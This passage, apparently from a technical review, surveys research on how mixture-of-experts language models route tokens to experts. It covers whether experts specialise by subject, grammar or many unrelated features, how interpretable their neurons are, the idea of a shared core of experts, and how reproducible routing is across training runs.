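A model's performance on a subject may also depend on particular neurons inside many experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the neurons within the experts by their importance for each subject and set the top 10 percent to zero. Performance on that subject's tasks dropped sharply, while removing the same number of low-importance neurons caused only a small drop. Because some of the top neurons were shared by several subjects, the result shows that the model needs these neurons for the subject tested, but not that it can do without them for other subjects.

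## What routing looks like in trained language models

Researchers can also leave a trained model unchanged and record which tokens reach each expert. This takes much less computation than retraining, since it needs only a finished model and some text. Early results conflicted, with some suggesting that experts divide text by subject and others that they divide it by grammar or by individual word.

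### Observations from 2017 to 2024

A 2017 table by Shazeer and colleagues gives examples of what three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model handled. One expert handled the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a critical". This role combines grammar with meaning, and few people would think of it when dividing up the work by hand. Three experts are too few to show whether the others had equally clear roles.

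In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph and colleagues at Google found that some experts received mostly punctuation, while others received articles, verbs or proper names. In a model trained on many languages, they found no experts that specialized in particular languages. Lasy and colleagues say that the degree of specialization in this work varied dramatically, which made the routing hard to interpret.

In 2024, Mistral AI tested whether the experts in its Mixtral model specialized by subject. Its researchers used the Pile, a public collection that labels each text by source, such as scientific papers, computer code or medical research. For each expert, they calculated what share of its tokens came from each source. They did not "observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic", and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than subject.

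Two more open models followed in the same year. OpenMoE found that routing depended mostly on the token itself, regardless of context. OLMoE reported clearer subject patterns, with experts chosen more often for broad fields such as code.

### Why the answers differed

These models had different numbers of experts, and that number affects how specialized an expert can look. Suppose 3 percent of the tokens in a collection are legal text and the router sends all of them to expert 1. Mixtral runs 2 of its 8 experts per token, so with an even load each expert handles a quarter of all tokens. Legal text would then make up only 12 percent of the tokens expert 1 handles. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts per token, it would make up 48 percent.

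Routing also relies on different information in different models and layers. Lasy and colleagues tested how well the current token alone predicts which experts run. The F1 score was 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that runs 4 of 32 experts, it was 0.47 in layer 4, 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20.

The measures also overlap. "Insulin" occurs mostly in medical text, so an expert that selects tokens purely by identity may still appear to favour medicine. The results also depend on whether the router assigns single tokens or whole texts. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) reports that models trained to route whole sequences made similar expert choices across subjects and languages, while models that routed single tokens behaved very differently.

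Load balancing over small batches could partly explain why ST-MoE had no language experts. Later models do show some division by language. Bandarkar and others (2026), cited by Lasy and colleagues, found experts that are used more for particular languages. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared English and Hebrew in models from the Qwen and Nemotron families. In most layers, Hebrew tokens were concentrated on fewer experts than English tokens were, though those experts don't necessarily handle only Hebrew.

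To see whether Mixtral's result still holds, Lasy and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all the text, so a value of 1 means no preference. The model runs 4 of its 32 experts on each token, which makes 8 the highest possible value when the load is even. If the router sent all the tokens from one source to the same four experts, those four would score 8 for that source and the rest would score 0. In the three layers they examined, most values were close to 1 or below it, though a few experts had strong preferences for code or scientific papers. This is good evidence against a division by source, but as Lasy and colleagues point out, the experts could still be divided in a way that cuts across sources, such as by grammar.

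*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes the subject patterns that do appear to similarities between token vectors. A router computes its scores from the token's vector, so texts with similar vectors use similar experts. Texts from different datasets tend to have different vectors and so use different experts, even if no expert has a subject of its own. In some models, however, very different texts also used the same experts. An expert's inputs can therefore be hard to describe even when their vectors are easy to tell apart.

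### Reading single neurons

Some researchers have studied whether the neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than those of dense models. Elhage and colleagues had expected less superposition, the packing of several features into one neuron, when only some experts run. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in *Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) using toy models, tiny networks trained on artificial features. Superposition decreased as the share of active experts fell, and individual experts represented features more separately than comparable dense networks did.

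In a mixture-of-experts model, a feature only has to share neurons with other features that the router sends to the same expert. In a dense layer with five neurons and 20 features, some neurons must represent several features. If a router instead splits the 20 features evenly among four experts with five neurons each, every feature can have its own neuron.

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 trained language models, six of them dense. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and program code, and simple properties such as whether a token contains a capital letter. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They then compared how active each neuron was on the two halves:

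difference for neuron j = | average activity with the concept − average activity without it |

They kept the k neurons with the largest differences and trained a simple classifier to recognize the concept from those neurons alone, a method called k-sparse probing. They trained on three quarters of the tokens and tested on the rest. If the classifier scores high with a single neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely. If the score becomes high only with 32 or 64 neurons, the concept is spread over many of them.

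The experts did better than the dense models on nearly every concept, and the gap was largest with a single neuron, where experts often scored almost perfectly. OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters but seven times as many active ones. The advantage was smallest in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, the largest share in the study. Herbst and colleagues conclude that running fewer experts does more than adding parameters to make neurons easier to interpret.

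The comparison probably overstates the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer of a dense model, or from any expert in any layer of a mixture. This gave them 1,024 places to search in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, compared with 32 in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, which can upset the even split between examples and non-examples. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are examples of a concept, a classifier that labels every token an example has an F1 score of 0.95. Part of the mixtures' advantage may therefore come from the router's sorting rather than from the neurons. Testing dense neurons on tokens sorted in the same way would show how large that part is.

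### One-sentence labels

Encouraged by the neuron results, Herbst and colleagues used the procedure from the opening section to label whole experts. They measured an expert's contribution to a token as its gate value times the length of its output vector. They gave the labelling model the passages where this contribution peaked, along with the three tokens that the expert's output promoted most at each peak.

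They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, compared with the 0.67 that a judge would get by accepting everything. Scores were highest, often above 0.9, in Qwen3, which runs the smallest share of its experts.

Many of the labels describe small jobs. In layer 1 of OLMoE, one expert helps complete chemical and biological words by favouring suitable word pieces. An expert in the middle of ERNIE continues phrases after words such as "and" or "or". Other experts specialize in a subject, such as patents and legal citations, or the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues see a loose progression through the layers, from word pieces to grammar, then knowledge of subjects, and finally formatting. This would also help explain why earlier researchers found different kinds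 of specialization.

To check the labels against the model's predictions, the team picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 short test cases for each label. Each case contained a word that should activate the expert and a word that the expert should then make more likely. For example, the second "the" in "the elephant in the room" should activate an expert on idioms, which should make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word, and often it contributed the most.

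The control cases are less informative. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert out 80 percent of the time. But OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts, so a random choice would leave any given expert out 87.5 percent of the time. The useful result is that the router consistently chose each expert on the sentences written for it, though this doesn't show that the model needed that expert.

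The best-known example is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which closes brackets in LaTeX. Its label had a perfect F1 score of 1.0. Herbst and colleagues also measured how unusual its inputs and outputs were. They sorted the vocabulary into groups of related tokens and compared the expert's distribution over the groups, P, with the layer's average, Q:

specialization = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

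Here M is the average of P and Q, and Σ adds up over the groups. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no groups in common. For example, suppose there are two groups, and one makes up half of the layer's tokens but 90 percent of an expert's. That expert scores about 0.15.

The table gives the scores for three OLMoE experts, first with the vocabulary in 10 broad groups and then in 5,000 narrow ones.

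| Expert's label, shortened | F1 of label | Inputs, 10 groups | Inputs, 5,000 groups | Outputs, 10 groups | Outputs, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Rules of role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Asian and African names | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The LaTeX expert receives nearly the same mixture of tokens as the rest of its layer, but its output favours a narrow set of tokens. The expert on role-playing games mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and it tends to contribute most just before a game term. An expert's specialty can therefore be obvious in its output but not in the tokens it receives. The expert on names, by contrast, has distinctive inputs and varied outputs.

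In the late layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as support for their main conclusion, that experts specialize in narrow tasks and not in broad subjects. The scores show that the outputs are selective within broad categories, but an expert with a dozen unrelated narrow specialties could also score highly, so a high score doesn't mean that an expert has only one.

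### The superposed specialization hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts have many unrelated specialties, which they call the superposed specialization hypothesis, by analogy with neurons that represent several features. The alternative, which they call the domain specialization hypothesis, is that the same expert handles related categories. Both hypotheses are based on the fact that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts.

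One of their two reasons is that an expert can use the same neurons for two features with little interference if the features rarely occur together. Electronic components and bruises seldom come up in the same context, so one expert can handle both. An expert that handled both diseases and anatomy would have to keep them apart, because they often come up together. The router should therefore benefit from sending dissimilar categories to the same expert.

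This argument fits well with the toy models, because each neuron inside an expert can respond to one feature even if the features are unrelated. An expert can therefore have neurons that are easy to interpret without having a single subject as a whole. Herbst and colleagues assumed that the router also sends each expert a family of related inputs.

The other reason is that balancing load within small batches gives each expert tokens from many subjects. This applies less to models that balance load over large, varied batches.

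To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate a model's vectors as sums of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. For gpt-oss-20b, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 active per token, depending on the version. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as words for physical injuries. Using these features in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the researchers predicted which experts would run with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 using the token alone. Predictions generally improved as they used more of the active features, so routing seems to depend on many features together.

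For each expert, they picked the 20 features that did most to raise its score above the cut-off for selection. They had a language model describe each feature, then grouped all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, all its features should fall into one cluster. If the features were random, the expected number of clusters would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

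because each feature misses a given cluster with a probability of 49/50. The averages were 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B. The experts' features were thus somewhat more related than random ones, but far from a single subject.

The prediction that an expert's features will all fall into one cluster is strict, because a subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The procedure also always picks 20 features, even if the most important five already describe the expert. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, which hides any specialty that experts share. The chance level of 16.6 clusters assumes that clusters are equal in size. If they are unequal, random features would fall into fewer clusters, so the experts may be closer to random than they appear. These problems cast more doubt on the exact degree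 of coherence than on the conclusion that experts cover several unrelated things.

For example, their explanation of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists a mixture of bruises and other injuries, code and technical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. A description like this may predict routing, but it fails the recognition test because it doesn't name a task.

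Lasy and colleagues generated such explanations automatically with a method called RouterInterp. For each of an expert's 45 most important features, they gave a language model passages in which the feature was active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. The model then wrote one explanation covering all the features. Another language model used that explanation to predict which of 100 new passages contained tokens sent to the expert, as 15 of them did. The table gives average F1 scores.

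| Explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels written by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The improvement depended on the features, since a language model that saw full passages without them scored only 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Even 0.49 is a modest score. About half of the passages that RouterInterp's explanations selected were wrong, and the explanations missed over a third of the correct ones. In a small check, human raters agreed with the judging model about as often as they agreed with each other, so an unreliable judge is probably not the main problem.

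### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two teams describe different parts of an expert's work. Herbst and colleagues collected passages from a sample of two million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert receives about 250,000. The expert's label depends only on the 40 passages with the highest peaks. They used 20 of these to write the label and 10 of the other 20 to test it. The labels' high scores show that the peaks have something in common, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the tokens, which Lasy and colleagues tried to predict.

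When Lasy and colleagues applied the earlier method to ordinary routed tokens, its scores fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of this drop comes from the test, because F1 scores fall when fewer of the passages are correct. Suppose a label leads the judge to accept 80 percent of the correct passages and 20 percent of the wrong ones. With ten passages of each kind, its F1 score is 0.80. With 15 correct and 85 wrong passages, it is 0.55, although the label is just as accurate. The judge's stricter instructions also contributed. The rest of the drop is probably due to the labels being too narrow, since 19 percent of those for OLMoE scored exactly zero.

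One failure that Herbst and colleagues describe supports the other team's account. The labelling model described an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE as predicting the second half of common abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages. The other nine included file paths, a web address and the beginnings of "jungle" and "Nissen". The judge accepted only correct passages but missed 70 percent of them. Other failures had simpler causes. One expert responded to ordinary verbs after words such as "to" and "can", but its label mentioned only verbs of achievement. A better label might have described that expert in a single phrase.

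The remaining disagreement is about which tokens should define an expert's role. If an expert's output is close to zero on most tokens and large only on LaTeX, calling it a LaTeX expert is reasonable, even if the router sends it many other tokens. But if its many small outputs add up to more than its peaks, the label may leave out most of what it does. If the 40 peaks were each a hundred times as large as the expert's typical output, they would still make up less than 2 percent of its total output over 250,000 tokens. The label may also fit many of the smaller outputs. Neither team measured what share of the total output the label covers, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

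With many more experts, the two descriptions could agree more closely, because each expert would have fewer categories to handle. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites Monet, a language model with far more experts than usual, some of which specialize in chemical compounds, electromagnetism or diseases. It notes that in models with relatively few experts, several experts may cover the same set of unrelated concepts. Lasy and colleagues agree that more experts can make routing easier to interpret, but point out that such designs use more experts than most strong open models do.

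### A core used for every subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that routers rely mostly on a few experts for every subject. The researchers tested three open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine fields. In each layer, they ranked the experts for each field by average router weight. They then selected the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80 percent of the fields, where k is the number of experts the model normally runs. From these, they kept the ones with the best combination of a high average rank and a stable rank across fields, which they call a "standing committee".

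| Model | Routed experts per token | Size of core in three sample layers | Core's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 2 to 3 | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 3 to 4 | 61–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 3 to 5 | 51–67% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a core despite having two shared experts meant to handle common knowledge. On average, any two fields had nearly the same top experts; in OLMoE, they shared between seven and eight of their top eight. The core experts often processed words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the core handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, and that the other experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. When they suppressed the core in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct answers fell from 39 percent to between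 3 and 12 percent, but they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts.

The concentration may come partly from the team's default of recording the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, such as "Answer:", and the same word in the same role tends to go to the same experts. The size of the effect also suggests that this position is unusual, because four of 64 experts would carry about 6 percent of the routing weight under an even load, and training penalizes large departures from this. The team also analyzed web text, but its main figures come from the multiple-choice questions.

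Other measurements show more variation between inputs. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* found that two different questions put to the same model shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts. PreMoE found that different subjects shared at most 16 percent of their top two experts in DeepSeek-R1, though they shared most of their top 128. The core in OLMoE also depended on how many experts ran. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced the number from eight to six, only 39 percent of the core's members remained in it, and only 17 percent remained when four ran. Some experts are probably useful for nearly all text, which would make sense if they handle common words, but the evidence doesn't yet show that a fixed core dominates everywhere.

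### Whether the same division returns

All these descriptions apply to a single trained model. Testing whether the same patterns recur in another training run starts with matching the experts of the two runs. Reordering experts together with their router weights doesn't change what a model computes, so two models can look completely different until their experts are matched. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes how to match them from the weights, first finding the best one-to-one pairing of experts and then matching the neurons within each pair.

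The clearest positive result comes from images. *PRISM* (2026) describes a mixture of experts that learns from several existing vision models, called teachers. After its developers matched the experts from runs with different random starting weights, they found that different teachers activated different groups of experts, and that this pattern recurred in every run. The groups were distinct in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one. This roughly passes the recurrence test, but the teachers provided a ready-made division that ordinary text lacks. In language models, Ternovtsii and Bilak found a partial match between the words most associated with experts in two runs, which is weaker evidence of recurrence.

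Very small changes to a training run can alter the routing. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small language models with identical starting weights, data and settings, and changed only how the work was divided among computer processes. This affects the results only through rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. By the end of training, the router chose a different set of experts in 92 percent of cases, although the models predicted text equally well. Changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect.

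The differences began where two experts had almost equal scores. A change in the last digit of a score could then decide which expert ran. Only the chosen expert learned from that token, so the two runs drifted apart. By the end, the mixture's predictions differed between runs 80 percent as much as those of two models with different random starting weights. For a dense model of the same active size, trained at the same numerical precision, the figure was 12 percent.

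The 92 percent figure makes the routing look less stable than it was, because Xin counted a choice as different if even one of the experts had changed, and the main model ran 4 of 16. If each chosen expert had a 53 percent chance of being chosen again, independently of the others, 92 percent of the sets would differ. Under random selection, that chance would be 25 percent, so this rough estimate suggests that many experts kept some of their old inputs.

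The same problem affects Xin's finding that routing becomes less reproducible with more and smaller experts. When the model ran 2 of 8 experts, 68 percent of the sets changed, and when it ran 8 of 32 or 16 of 64, practically all did. Larger sets are more likely to contain at least one change, which could explain most of this increase.

When Xin switched to a different division of the work 84 percent of the way through training, only 15 percent of the expert sets changed, compared with about 60 percent when the switch came after 10 percent of training. Labels may therefore be much more likely to still apply after a small change late in training than after a new run from the beginning.

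The experiment shows that an expert's number doesn't reliably indicate its role in a retrained model, even when the developer repeats the same recipe. Xin did not match experts between runs by their roles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a role, such as the LaTeX expert's, would reappear under another number. The models were also tiny, with at most 117 million parameters, and trained on only 20 million tokens.
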